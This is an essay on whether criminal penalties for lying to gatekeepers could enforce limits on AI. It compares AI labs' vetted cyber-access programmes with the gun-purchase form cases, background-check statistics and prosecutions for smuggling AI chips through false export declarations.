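# Punishing Lies to Gatekeepers as a Way to Enforce Limits on AI

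## What it means to punish a lie to a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a party that controls access to something and can refuse it. Gun dealers, banks, exporters and auditors are all gatekeepers, and many governments make it a crime to lie to them about certain facts, such as who the real buyer is or where the goods will end up. A person usually commits one of these false-statement offences as soon as they knowingly give the false answer, whether or not anyone is harmed. AI labs, meaning companies that develop advanced AI models and sell access to them, now ask some of their users similar questions, so limits on AI might be enforced in the same way.

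The labs have gone furthest in computer security. A model that can find holes in a company's network helps both the staff who have to close them and criminals who want to get in, and a request for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) can look the same from either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore runs automatic filters that can interrupt such work for ordinary users, and loosens them for people it has vetted. As of October 2026, applicants to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* give details of themselves and their organisation for an identity check, describe their security work, and attest to the security controls that their tier of access requires. OpenAI has a parallel programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for defensive work on systems that the applicant owns or has permission to test. Individual applicants go through a government ID check, according to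 Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

Suppose an applicant with no security job says he is a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their own systems) and invents a small consultancy. He gets access to the lab's model, and three months later he uses it to break into a hospital's records. Prosecutors could charge him with the break-in, the conduct the lab's questions were meant to prevent, or with the lie on his application. Or a regulator could pursue the lab for letting him in without finding out whether the consultancy existed.

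Each of these can happen without the others. If the lab sees through the story and turns him away, he has still lied, but there is no break-in to punish and the lab has done nothing wrong. A real penetration tester could answer every question truthfully and then commit a break-in a year later. And a lab might approve a hundred honest applicants without checking any of them, which hurts nobody until it approves someone who means harm.

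### The parts of a false-statement offence

Most offences of this kind consist of knowingly giving a false answer to a question, with a maximum penalty set by statute. Some statutes also require the lie to be material, meaning that it could have influenced the decision it was told to influence. The most general American example is *18 U.S. Code § 1001*, which originated in a statute of 1863. Anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of any of the three branches of the federal government faces up to five years in prison, or eight if the matter involves terrorism or certain sex offences. Conspiring with others to tell the lie is a separate crime with the same five-year maximum, according to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024).

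The Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual*, a handbook for federal tax prosecutors, lists five things that the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt: that the defendant made a statement or used a document, that it was false, that it was material, that the defendant acted knowingly and willfully, and that the statement concerned an activity within a federal agency's jurisdiction. Courts have defined what each element requires over many decisions, and several of these would matter to anyone drafting a similar offence for AI.

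A volunteered lie can violate Section 1001, whether sworn or unsworn, spoken or written, even if no law required the person to say anything. But to convict someone of concealing a fact, prosecutors must show that the person had a legal duty to disclose it. Such duties come from statutes, regulations and government forms. A direct question on a form largely avoids this problem, because an applicant who could otherwise have kept the fact to himself must now state it, decline to answer, or lie.

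What counts as false also depends on the wording of the question. Courts accept literal truth as a defence, but they interpret that defence narrowly. In *United States v. Good* (2003), a federal appeals court reversed a woman's conviction because she had truthfully denied having been convicted of the offences the question listed. She had a conviction for a similar offence that was not on the list. In 2019, a different appeals court refused the defence to a man who, when a tax agent showed him a picture of his sister, identified her by an alias she had adopted. A lab that requires applicants to name their employer and the systems to be tested gives them much less room to mislead with a literally true answer than a lab that asks "Do you work in security?"

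A statement is material if it had a natural tendency to influence the decision-maker, or was capable of doing so. Since *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), this has been a question for the jury. A statement can be material even if nobody reads or believes it. One defendant, who had sent false forms to the tax authorities, argued that the amounts were too ludicrous for any agent to accept. The court replied that large amounts make a form harder to ignore. By the same reasoning, if a lab grants access based on job titles, an invented title would be material even if the reviewer spotted the lie at once. This matters for a gatekeeper who handles thousands of applications, because under a stricter rule a liar could submit one story after another without risking punishment until one of them worked.

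Knowledge is the hardest element, and courts disagree about what it requires. An applicant who carelessly overstates her experience commits no offence under section 1001. Some appeals courts require only that the defendant spoke deliberately and knew the statement was false. Others also require that the defendant knew, in a general way, that the conduct was unlawful. The Department of Justice takes the more demanding view and tells its prosecutors to follow it even where the local court would accept less. The defendant need not know which statute applies or that the matter falls within federal jurisdiction, and several courts treat deliberate blindness to the truth as knowledge. A plain warning above the signature line would presumably help prove knowledge more than a box ticked at the end of forty paragraphs of terms.

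A defendant also cannot excuse a lie by arguing that the government had no right to ask the question. In *Bryson v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court observed that the legal system offers ways to challenge the government's right to ask, and that "lying is not one of them". A person may refuse to answer or may answer honestly. These rules protect the government's own business. Courts have applied section 1001 to some lies told to private firms under federal supervision, but it may not cover lies told to an AI lab.

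### Kraakman's gatekeepers

In the AI example, a company asks the questions. The best-known account of why the law might want a private company in that position is *Gatekeepers*, by the Harvard law professor Reinier Kraakman (1986). It examined liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. Kraakman was thinking mainly of financial crime. For example, a company will struggle to sell shares on fraudulent accounts if no accountant will sign the accounts, so the law can put pressure on the accountant.

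Kraakman set four conditions for using this strategy, which Zittrain later applied to the internet in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006). The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers must have failed to deter it. Private incentives for gatekeeping must be missing or too weak. The gatekeeper must be able and willing to stop the misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or what alternatives the market offers him. Legal rules must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, since a gatekeeper with legal duties has a more awkward relationship with everybody it serves.

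AI labs meet some of these conditions better than others. A hacker who lives abroad and works under a false name is hard to punish directly, so the first condition looks satisfied, at least for cyberattacks. The evidence on the second is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI built their vetting programmes as their own products, which suggests that they have some private incentive to vet, but each lab also earns money from the people it admits.

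The weak point of gatekeeping is its reliability. In a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Kraakman (1998) wrote that when misconduct is intentional, much depends on how easily wrongdoers can contract around honest gatekeepers. An applicant whom one lab refuses can try another, or run a freely downloadable model on his own machine. Checks can also vary within one lab's arrangements. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude, does not yet support human review of automated safety warnings, so Anthropic limits its programme there to customers who have a separate set of safeguards.

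How much work detection takes depends on what sort of gatekeeping the law expects. In Kraakman's terms, whistleblowers report suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, bouncers turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones watch and influence a client over a long relationship. Anthropic acts as a bouncer when an application arrives. Afterwards it acts more like a chaperone, because the programme by default requires customers to let it retain data, which it uses to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw a grant.

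Kraakman's theory concerns punishing the gatekeeper, which has drawbacks that punishing the liar avoids. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to the liability of individuals and firms for their own wrongs deters misconduct more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to establish. Liability may also discourage gatekeepers from looking for wrongdoing. Kraakman reports an argument by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen that a company that monitors its employees more closely prevents more crime but also gathers evidence that can convict the company, so it may monitor less than it should. Early online services faced a similar problem. In the 1990s, American courts treated CompuServe as a passive distributor of its subscribers' posts but held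 Prodigy, which screened posts, to the stricter standard of a publisher. Zittrain recounts that the Prodigy court acknowledged the company might now want to become more passive. Congress soon overrode the decision by statute. An AI lab that was liable for whatever its application forms revealed would likewise have a reason to ask applicants for less information.

A penalty on the liar gives the lab no such reason. It could also make the lab a better gatekeeper on Kraakman's own terms, because a lab that receives mostly true answers can stop more misconduct for less money. Some proposals punish both the liar and the gatekeeper. *How to Count AIs* (2026) would require AI agents, programs that act and make transactions on someone's behalf, to carry registered credentials. It suggests civil and criminal penalties for presenting fraudulent credentials, and joint liability for businesses that fail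 to verify them.

### Why punish the lie at all

The break-in is already a crime, so a separate offence of lying is useful mainly because it lets the authorities act earlier. American tax prosecutors sometimes catch people after they have given a false refund claim to a commercial filing service but before the service has sent it to the government. Prosecutors cannot yet bring the usual charge of making a false claim, because the government has not received one. According to the Department of Justice, they can use section 1001 instead, because the defendant has already put the false document in motion. An offence of lying to AI labs would likewise let police act between the application and the attack, when the applicant may have done nothing else that a court could punish.

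The lie also leaves a record. Someone who just types a malicious request may leave little evidence of why, but an application for vetted access puts the applicant's name, his account of his work and the date in the lab's files. Anthropic also asks for a named officer's sign-off from companies that want to deliver security services to their own customers through Claude. The record's value depends on the identity check, because if the applicant used a stolen passport, the file identifies the passport's owner instead.

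Third, a lie is usually easier to prove than criminal intent. In security work the same request can be innocent or criminal, so a prosecutor who relies on the request has to show what the person meant to do with the result. An investigator can usually find out with a few phone calls whether a consultancy exists or whether a company gave permission to test its network. Section 1001 also makes proof easier because a single witness can establish that a statement was false, while the traditional perjury rule requires corroboration. The prosecutor must still show that the applicant knew the statement was false, but people are rarely mistaken about facts such as whether they have a job.

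The remaining argument is that punishing lies protects honest applicants. A federal appeals court, in a passage that the Department of Justice quotes, described section 1001 as a way to ensure that people give the government information on which it "confidently may rely". Gatekeepers also need information they can rely on. If a lab cannot trust what applicants write, it must investigate each of them or refuse most of them, which mainly hurts those who told the truth. Anthropic currently aims to respond within seven business days, which leaves limited time for enquiries.

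An obvious objection is that a man prepared to break into a hospital is probably prepared to lie about his job. If the prospect of prison for the break-in has not deterred him, a further penalty for lying on a form is unlikely to. The labs acknowledge this limit. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the page where organisations apply for vetted access, describes its identity and use-case requirements as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and says OpenAI relies on them in combination with other safeguards.

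The doubt is strongest for committed criminals and weaker for others who might lie to a lab. Resellers who want to pass access on to strangers, or employees who exaggerate their company's permission to test a client's system, have careers to lose and may never have thought of themselves as criminals. The doubt also does not affect the argument from timing, since a law that fails to deter the hospital hacker can still give police grounds to arrest him before he attacks the hospital. The older regimes for guns, exports and banking provide some evidence on whether such penalties deter in practice.

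### Three relationships in AI

A user lying to a lab is only one case in which a lie could defeat a limit on AI. A user who seeks restricted capabilities can lie about who he is, what his job is, whose systems he will test, or whether he will keep the access to himself. OpenAI, for example, forbids members of its programme to give outside customers access. The user is often an individual, sometimes in a country whose police will not help, and he may gain a few hours of a model's work by lying.

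Customers of cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, can lie on a larger scale. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of computing power, and a developer who does not own enough chips must rent them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers apply know-your-customer rules, the identity and risk checks that banks already carry out, to any customer who uses more than a set amount of computing power. Providers would verify identity and intent, check names against international watchlists and log usage, and penalties for noncompliance could rise from fines to bans and criminal prosecution. A customer might lie by using a shell company to hide a sanctioned buyer, or by giving a false account of what it is training. Such a customer has to pay large bills through a bank and keep machines running for weeks, so a false name is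 harder to keep up than it is for someone who buys a monthly subscription.

When an evaluator (a person or body outside the development team) tests a model or checks a developer's safety claims, the lab is the one answering questions. It could hand over a weaker version of the model than the one it plans to release, leave out bad test results, or understate the computing power it used. Threats of punishment may well carry more weight with a lab than with an anonymous user, because the lab is a known company with named officers and a great deal to lose.

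It is less clear whether the evaluator counts as a gatekeeper. In October 2025, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described a US bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would create a mandatory evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, make release conditional on compliance and impose steep daily fines on violators. Under such a law the evaluator could keep a model off the market, and section 1001 would clearly cover a developer's lie to it, because the developer would be lying to the federal government. An evaluator cannot keep a model off the market if the developer hires it and is free to ignore its report. A lie to that evaluator could be material only to somebody else's decision, such as a regulator's or a customer's.

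## Gun buyers and the form at the dealer's counter

Section 1001 mainly covers lies to the government. Gun buyers who lie usually lie to a shop, and Congress made that a separate offence in the Gun Control Act of 1968, which bars certain people from buying guns and relies on licensed dealers to turn them away. A gun dealer is more like an AI lab with an application form than most gatekeepers are, because it is a private business selling a restricted product to strangers, who answer questions about themselves and sign.

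### Buying a gun from a licensed dealer

A buyer normally has to come to the shop, show photo identification and fill in Form 4473, issued by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). He gives his name, address, date of birth and physical description, and discloses anything that would disqualify him, such as a felony conviction or a pending felony charge. He also states whether he is the actual buyer. This question, 21(a), includes a warning in bold type that he is not the actual buyer if he is acquiring the gun on behalf of someone else, although a genuine gift is allowed. In Question 21(n) he states whether he intends to pass the gun to anyone legally barred from having one. He then certifies that his answers are true and that he understands a false answer is a felony.

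The dealer sends the buyer's details to the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which the FBI runs, although some states do the checking themselves. FBI staff look for a matching record in national databases and tell the dealer to go ahead, refuse the sale, or wait. If the dealer has no definite answer after three business days, federal law allows the sale, though some states require a longer wait. Such a delay let a gunman buy his weapon before he killed nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. FBI inspectors later blamed the delay on slow and incomplete state and local records, according to the Free Beacon's *Prosecutions for Lying on Gun Background Checks Fall to New Low*. The dealer keeps the form after a sale so that police who find the gun at a crime scene can trace it to the person who signed.

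Two offences cover lies on the form. The main one, 18 U.S.C. 922(a)(6), covers knowingly false statements made while acquiring or trying to acquire a gun from a licensed dealer. The statement must be "intended or likely to deceive" the dealer about a fact material to the lawfulness of the sale, and the offence carries up to ten years in prison. The lesser offence, section 924(a)(1)(A), covers knowingly false statements about information that the law requires dealers to keep on file. It carries up to five years, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the lie was material.

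The main offence includes attempts, so a buyer who lies but doesn't get the gun has still committed it. The lie must bear on whether the sale is legal, which is a different materiality test from the one in section 1001.

Some of the buyer's answers are much easier to check than others. If he denies a felony conviction, a database check will often reveal it, and the dealer would then have to refuse him even if lying on the form were legal. But no database records who gave him the money or what he plans to do with the gun. On those questions, the dealer has little to rely on except the buyer's signature and the threat of punishment for lying. An AI lab is in the same position when it asks an applicant what he intends to do with a model.

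### Buying for someone else

The leading case on lying about who is buying a gun involved two men who could each have bought it legally. Bruce Abramski, a former police officer, offered to buy a Glock 19 handgun for his uncle, Angel Alvarez, because he thought his old police identification would get him a discount. Alvarez sent him a cheque for $400, marked "Glock 19 handgun" on the memo line. Abramski went to a licensed dealer, stated on the form that he was the actual buyer, passed the background check and took the gun to his uncle, who gave him a receipt. Federal agents found the receipt when they searched Abramski's home while investigating a different crime. He pleaded guilty to both false-statement offences but kept his right to appeal, and the judge sentenced him to five years' probation.

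The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion in *Abramski v. United States* (2014) first addressed Abramski's broader argument, that only the person standing at the counter matters under federal law. The statute requires dealers to identify and check the "person" to whom they sell, and does not mention straw buyers, people who obtain a restricted item in their own name for someone they don't disclose. Kagan concluded that the "person" is whoever pays for the gun and will take possession of it. Otherwise a felon could send a friend with a clean record, the dealer would run the check on the friend, and the form would lead the police to someone who might know almost nothing about the real owner. In one case Kagan cited, a straw buyer had bought military-style rifles, later found among Mexican gang members, for a man the buyer knew only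 as "El Mano".

Abramski's fallback argument was that his lie could not matter because his uncle, Alvarez, was allowed to own a gun. Kagan answered that the dealer could not legally have completed the sale if Abramski had told the truth, because Alvarez had not come to the shop, shown identification or had his record checked. It made no difference that Alvarez would have passed the check. Kagan compared Abramski to an eligible buyer who gives a false name, whom nobody would excuse just because he could have passed under his real one. She also pointed out that people with clean records can have bad reasons for hiding a purchase, citing an earlier case in which an eligible buyer had used straw buyers to build up an arsenal for an attack on the federal government.

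Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had created a crime that Congress had not. In ordinary English, he argued, a shop sells milk and eggs to the boy who comes in for them, even if his father gave him the money. Congress had also left people free to give guns away or resell them privately, which suggested a compromise that covered only the sale at the counter. If the statute was unclear, he added, the defendant should get the benefit of the doubt. History gave the dissent some support, since until 1995 the ATF had treated a straw buyer's lie as material only when the true buyer was ineligible. Kagan replied that courts owe no deference to the government's reading of a criminal statute, whether it is too broad or too narrow. Gifts and resales were different, she wrote, because in those cases the dealer really had sold to the person at the counter.

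Both sides agreed that Abramski had lied, but they disagreed about whether the question on the form went further than the law behind it. Legislators can avoid that dispute by defining the real customer in the statute, whether the rule covers guns, shell companies that buy AI chips, or people who open AI accounts for others. The case also shows how much the offence depends on a law restricting the sale. Abramski's answer was material because a truthful one would have made the sale illegal. When an AI lab turns applicants away under its own policy, no law would make it illegal to give them access, so a copy of section 922(a)(6) would need either a statute saying who may have access or a broader test of materiality.

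### Challenging the rule after lying about it

A court may find that the restriction a buyer lied to get around is unconstitutional. In August 2021 John Holden tried to buy a gun while facing a charge in Indiana of battering a public safety official. He answered no when asked whether he was under indictment or a similar formal charge for a serious crime. He pleaded guilty to making a false statement, then asked to withdraw the plea because a recent Supreme Court decision had expanded gun rights. The trial judge agreed that the ban on buying guns while under indictment violated the Second Amendment, and dismissed the case.

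The federal appeals court in Chicago reinstated the charge. Judge Frank Easterbrook (2023), in *United States v. Holden*, started from the rule in *Bryson* that an improper question does not excuse a lie. Prosecutors had charged Holden with lying to the dealer, not with breaking the ban. Easterbrook wrote that the power to collect accurate information "stands on a firmer footing" than the power to stop particular people from owning guns. Congress could not ban gun ownership for everyone whose surname starts with H, for example, but it could require buyers to give their real surnames. Holden could have told the truth and asked a court to declare that the ban did not apply to him.

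Easterbrook also rejected the argument that a lie about an invalid rule cannot be material. If Holden had disclosed the charge, the dealer or an official might have looked into it and found some other bar to the sale, such as an old conviction or an outstanding warrant. This part of the reasoning depends on the gun law having several restrictions that one answer can help enforce.

A year later the same court applied *Holden* to a woman who had given false home addresses on five forms in early 2022. She resold all five handguns, and two were used in shootings, one of them a murder. Police traced the guns to her through the dealers' records, went to the addresses she had given, and found an abandoned house and a resident who said the buyer had left years before. She eventually admitted selling the guns to a man she believed was affiliated with a Mexican drug cartel. In *United States v. Scheidt*,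 Judge Michael Scudder (2024) upheld her conviction, holding that an ordinary duty to give information does not infringe the right to bear arms. Her 18-month sentence also covered a lie to a federal agent.

These rulings would help a legislature that wanted truthful answers from AI users before courts had settled which limits on AI use are constitutional. But they involve questions that federal law required the dealer to ask, and it is not clear that they would extend to questions a lab chose itself.

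### What happens after a denial

Most people who lie about their records and fail the check face no prosecution. In GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2018), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, followed the denials from fiscal year 2017 through the system:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Federal background checks | 8,606,286 |
| Denials | 112,090 |
| Cases sent to ATF field divisions for investigation | 12,710 |
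| Prosecutions by June 2018 | 12 |

That is one prosecution for roughly every 9,300 denials. The figures cover only checks that the FBI ran. Of the 13 states that did all their own checking, ten told GAO that they did not investigate or prosecute denials. The other three investigated a high proportion of theirs, and one reported about 1,900 referrals for prosecution and about 470 convictions in 2017. That state's convictions in one year far outnumbered the cases federal prosecutors brought nationwide, which suggests that the low federal number was largely due to priorities.

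More recent federal figures are similar. According to the FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024), the bureau denied 116,587 transactions in 2023. ATF field divisions received 9,009 cases, some from states that run their own checks. By the end of the year prosecutors had indicted 14 people and convicted five, three for lying to a dealer and two for illegal possession. The indictment and conviction counts are probably a little low, because some cases from late 2023 would have reached court in 2024 and the ATF does not always record court case numbers.

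Federal prosecutors were once somewhat more willing to take cases against people denied a gun purchase. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the ATF referred 558 people for possible prosecution over denials between 2008 and 2015, and that prosecutors accepted 254 of them for consideration, fewer than 32 a year. They had considered 166 in 2003, according to the Free Beacon's account of the same audit.

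Prosecutors told Congress that they would rather pursue prohibited people who had obtained guns than those who lied and failed. They generally prosecuted denied buyers only when there was something worse than the lie, such as a record of violent felonies. Officials told GAO that these cases take a lot of work and may do little for public safety compared with other gun cases. State prosecutors added that it was hard to prove that buyers knew they were prohibited. A buyer who believes that an old conviction no longer counts, or who never understood that it was a felony, has made a mistake on the form but committed no crime.

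Some denied buyers have made no mistake. In 2023 the FBI received 22,615 challenges to denials and overturned 6,263 of the denials, or 28 percent. Another 17 percent of the challenges were unresolved at year's end. In about a quarter of the successful challenges, fingerprints showed that the record belonged to somebody else. Other common causes were incomplete state records and entries that should not have been in the FBI's files. If most of the successful challenges concerned that year's denials, about one denial in twenty was wrong. The true share may be higher because some wrongly refused buyers don't appeal.

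The inspector general's auditors had rated the FBI's denials 99.8 percent accurate. The two figures may be compatible, since an examiner can correctly apply a record that later turns out to be incomplete or to belong to someone else. But counting every denial as an unpunished lie overstates the number of people who lied.

Denials also have an effect when nobody is prosecuted. In 2023 the FBI told the ATF of 3,139 cases in which a prohibited buyer might already have the gun, mostly because the answer had come too late. In the other 97 percent of denials, the buyer apparently left without it. He may have found one elsewhere, since private sellers in many states do not have to run a check, but the dealer had done what the law required. The penalty for lying contributes little to this result. It may discourage some prohibited people from trying, though GAO found that the ATF had not assessed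 the deterrent value of even the cheapest follow-up, a warning letter to the person denied. The ATF then considered requiring these letters but decided that the costs outweighed the likely benefits.

Congress has since tried to get more use out of the denials. A 2022 law requires the FBI to alert state, local or tribal officers within 24 hours when a prohibited person tries to buy a gun. The FBI sent alerts on 124,412 checks in 2023, but the officers who receive them don't have to act.

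An AI lab could copy this arrangement at little expense by refusing applicants whose stories fail a check and reporting the worst of them to other labs or the police. The lab would also need an appeal process, because its records about strangers would probably be less reliable than the FBI's.

### The straw-purchasing offences of 2022

The denial figures are almost useless for measuring straw purchases, because traffickers choose buyers who will pass the check. A prohibited person who fills in the form himself risks a denial, but if he pays somebody with a clean record to do it, the sale goes through and the lie is discovered only if the gun turns up at a crime scene or somebody talks.

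Until 2022 federal law had no offence aimed at buying a gun for a prohibited person. Dineen Baker, a lawyer at the ATF, explains in the *Department of Justice Journal of Federal Law and Practice* (2024) that prosecutors often had to charge straw buyers with making false statements on the form. The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, passed after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, added two offences. Section 932 punishes anyone who buys a gun, or conspires to buy one, for someone they know or have reasonable cause to believe is prohibited, or who they know intends to use it in a felony or a drug crime. The maximum is 15 years, or 25 if the buyer knew or had reason to believe that the gun would be used in such a crime. Section 933 punishes trafficking, which means passing on or receiving a gun with reason to believe that the recipient's possession would be a felony. A single gun is enough,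 and the maximum is 15 years.

The 15-year maximum is a modest increase over the ten years already possible for lying to a dealer. The difference in the sentences judges actually imposed may have mattered more. Abramski received probation, and the woman in *Scheidt*, who bought five guns a few months before the new law, received 18 months. Congress told the federal Sentencing Commission to raise the recommended sentences for straw purchasing enough to deter even people with little criminal history, while taking account of coercion and domestic violence. Straw buyers are often sympathetic defendants, and a charge of lying on a form does little to show what the lie made possible.

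The new offences also cover the person who organises the purchase. He signs nothing, so a prosecutor relying on the form has to charge him with helping or conspiring with the buyer to lie, or wait to catch him with the gun. In a 2022 case in Des Moines, a gang member with a felony conviction recruited a woman who bought pistols for him from three dealers in less than a month, lying on the form each time. She was convicted of straw purchasing and he was convicted of conspiracy to commit it. His sentence of some thirty years also covered a pistol that he had converted into a machine gun. A man in Texas who admitted trafficking more than 100 guns received 80 months under section 933. These were worse crimes than Abramski's, so the sentences cannot be compared directly with his.

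By June 2024, two years after the law passed, the department had charged 525 defendants in 280 cases under the two sections. That is far more than the 14 indictments a year over denials, and it fits prosecutors' stated preference for cases in which someone obtained a gun. It does not prove that the law increased the number of straw buyers prosecuted, because some of the 525 would previously have faced false-statement charges. Prosecutors still bring those charges too. In a recent Pennsylvania case, the Justice Department accused one defendant of buying about 33 guns from dealers across several counties, and charged the new conspiracy offenses alongside false statements on Form 4473.

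So the claim that the paperwork offence was too weak is only partly right. It described trafficking poorly and led to light sentences for people who had supplied guns to criminals. But it is still the easier charge to prove, and it covers some purchases that section 932 does not. Abramski would have committed no offence under section 932, because his uncle was not prohibited from having a gun and, as far as anyone showed, planned no crime. The 2022 offences also did nothing about buyers who were denied a gun and went unpunished for lying, since prosecutors could already charge them with a felony carrying a ten-year maximum and chose not to.

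The form also cannot control every gun sale. The ATF's study of its trafficking investigations, which Baker cites, found that the most common channel was unlicensed dealing by private persons, in 40.7 percent of cases, with straw purchasing second. The offence in section 922(a)(6) also depends on the dealer being honest, because the lie must be intended or likely to deceive him. In a 2025 indictment, the Justice Department alleged that a Houston couple had bought a gun store and directed its sales to their own straw buyers, as part of a ring that obtained about 170 guns destined for North Korea. If that is true, the false answers on the forms deceived nobody at the store. Prosecutors charged the couple with conspiracy to traffic firearms, which does not require anyone to have believed the form.

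## Export declarations and the smuggling of AI chips

A company that exports AI chips has to consider where the goods will go after the sale, whereas a gun dealer's duties mostly end when an approved buyer leaves the shop. Developers train and run large AI models on specialised chips, many of them Nvidia's, which manufacturers build into servers costing hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Exporting the most advanced chips to China requires a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. In 2023 and 2024 an exporter could send servers containing the same chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence. An American manufacturer with a customer in Kuala Lumpur therefore had to rely largely on the customer's word that the servers would stay there. This limit on AI already depends on punishing people who lie about where the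 servers will go.

This kind of deception predates AI chips. The *United States Attorneys' Bulletin* (2013), a Justice Department journal, described buyers who told American manufacturers that goods were going to a third country for a legitimate use, then passed them on to someone the law barred from having them.

### What the buyer and the exporter declare

Exporting a server from the United States usually involves at least two declarations. The buyer makes one to the manufacturer, and the exporter or its shipping agent files another electronically with the government. If the destination requires a licence, the exporter must also apply to BIS.

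The buyer's declaration is an end-use statement, which sets out who will use the goods, where, and for what. The U.S. Department of Justice's March 2026 press release *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes one. Prosecutors allege that in October 2023 Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware company for about $170 million, on behalf of a company in Thailand, and that 600 of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not destined for China or any other country under heightened restrictions. According to prosecutors, he and two partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, had meant the servers for China from the start.

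Such a signed statement also helps the seller show that it didn't know about a planned violation. This matters because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the part of the export regulations that lists violations and penalties, forbids anyone to sell or ship a controlled item knowing that a violation is about to occur. Section 764.2(g) also prohibits false or misleading statements in connection with an export, whether made directly to a US agency or "indirectly through any other person". A buyer therefore lies to the government if it deceives a manufacturer that then repeats the story in its own paperwork.

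Exporters submit the electronic filing through the Automated Export System, recording what they are shipping, to whom and to which country. The offence of lying in a filing is in Title 13 of the U.S. Code, which otherwise deals with the census, because the government also uses the filings for trade statistics. Anyone who knowingly submits false or misleading export information, or knowingly fails to file, faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000 per violation. The same penalties apply to anyone who knowingly uses the system to further illegal activity, so a smuggler would gain little by arguing that each entry was literally true.

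| Declaration | Who makes it, and to whom | Offence | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use statement | Buyer, to the seller | 15 CFR 764.2(g), through another person | 20 years and $1 million, if willful |
| Electronic export filing | Exporter or its agent, to the government | 13 U.S.C. 305 | 5 years and $10,000 per violation |
| Licence application | Exporter, to BIS | 15 CFR 764.2(g), directly | 20 years and $1 million, if willful |

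The 20-year maximum comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The Act sets the same criminal penalty for every unlawful act it lists. The list includes false statements, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute, so a willful lie about an export carries the same maximum as the illegal export itself. Gun law, by contrast, sets a maximum of ten years for lying to the dealer and 15 for buying on behalf of a prohibited person.

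BIS can also punish the liar without a criminal court, either with a fine or with an order denying export privileges, which can stop the person from sending or receiving American goods that the regulations cover. For a company whose business is importing American servers, such an order would probably hurt more than a fine. The wording of section 764.2(g) does not require the person to have known that the statement was false, although a criminal conviction requires willfulness. The word "material" in the provision applies only to facts that someone falsifies or conceals, not to false statements in general. BIS therefore has less to prove than a prosecutor using section 1001.

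Under the same regulations, a declaration continues in effect after it is signed. The signer must tell BIS in writing about any change of "material fact or intention" as soon as they learn something that would alert a reasonably prudent person to it. A gun buyer who honestly intends to keep a pistol but sells it a year later told the truth on the form, whereas an importer who honestly intends to keep his servers in Kuala Lumpur but later accepts an offer from Shenzhen has to report the change before he ships anything.

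A rule like this would cover a penetration tester who was honest at first and later turned to crime, but he would be unlikely to tell the lab. The duty would be more effective in companies, where an employee who notices that the business has changed may not want to take part in the crime.

### A lie that stopped at the seller

English's order failed because people at the two American companies grew suspicious. In January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards it. Then, in emails about an upcoming compliance review, he asked the hardware company to copy in Zheng and Kelly. The company replied that Zheng's firm was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. The chip manufacturer then tried to verify the Thai end user and could not. In April 2024 English tried again to buy servers, 500 of them, with a second Thai company and a signed End User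 Certification, but that sale failed too.

All three men are presumed innocent, and none of the servers in those orders reached China. The case still shows a limit in section 764.2(g). On a natural reading, the section covers a false statement only if it reaches the government, directly or through someone else. If the seller refuses the order and files nothing, the lie never reaches the government. The regulations also forbid attempts and conspiracies, and prosecutors charged the three men with conspiring to smuggle and to violate export controls. Prosecutors might also be able to charge such a lie as wire fraud against the seller, but that depends on general fraud law.

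AI labs do not normally pass their applicants' answers to a government agency, so a copy of the export provision would miss most lies told to labs. To cover those lies, Congress would have to either require labs to file the answers with an agency or make it an offence to lie to the lab itself, as it did with gun dealers.

The case also shows how prosecutors might prove that somebody knew a declaration was false. They say they have the group's text messages. In one exchange, Kelly wrote that the sellers wanted more details about the company's customers and revenue, and English replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier. In another, Zheng told Kelly to remove every mention of China from a message seeking new partners, because it would attract the US government's attention.

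### The case against Liaw, Chang and Sun

The largest case so far involves people inside the company that was supposed to do the checking. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer of AI servers. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer", has since pleaded guilty. What follows is only alleged against Liaw and Chang.

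According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States. They went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Neither the defendants nor the manufacturer had a licence to send them there.

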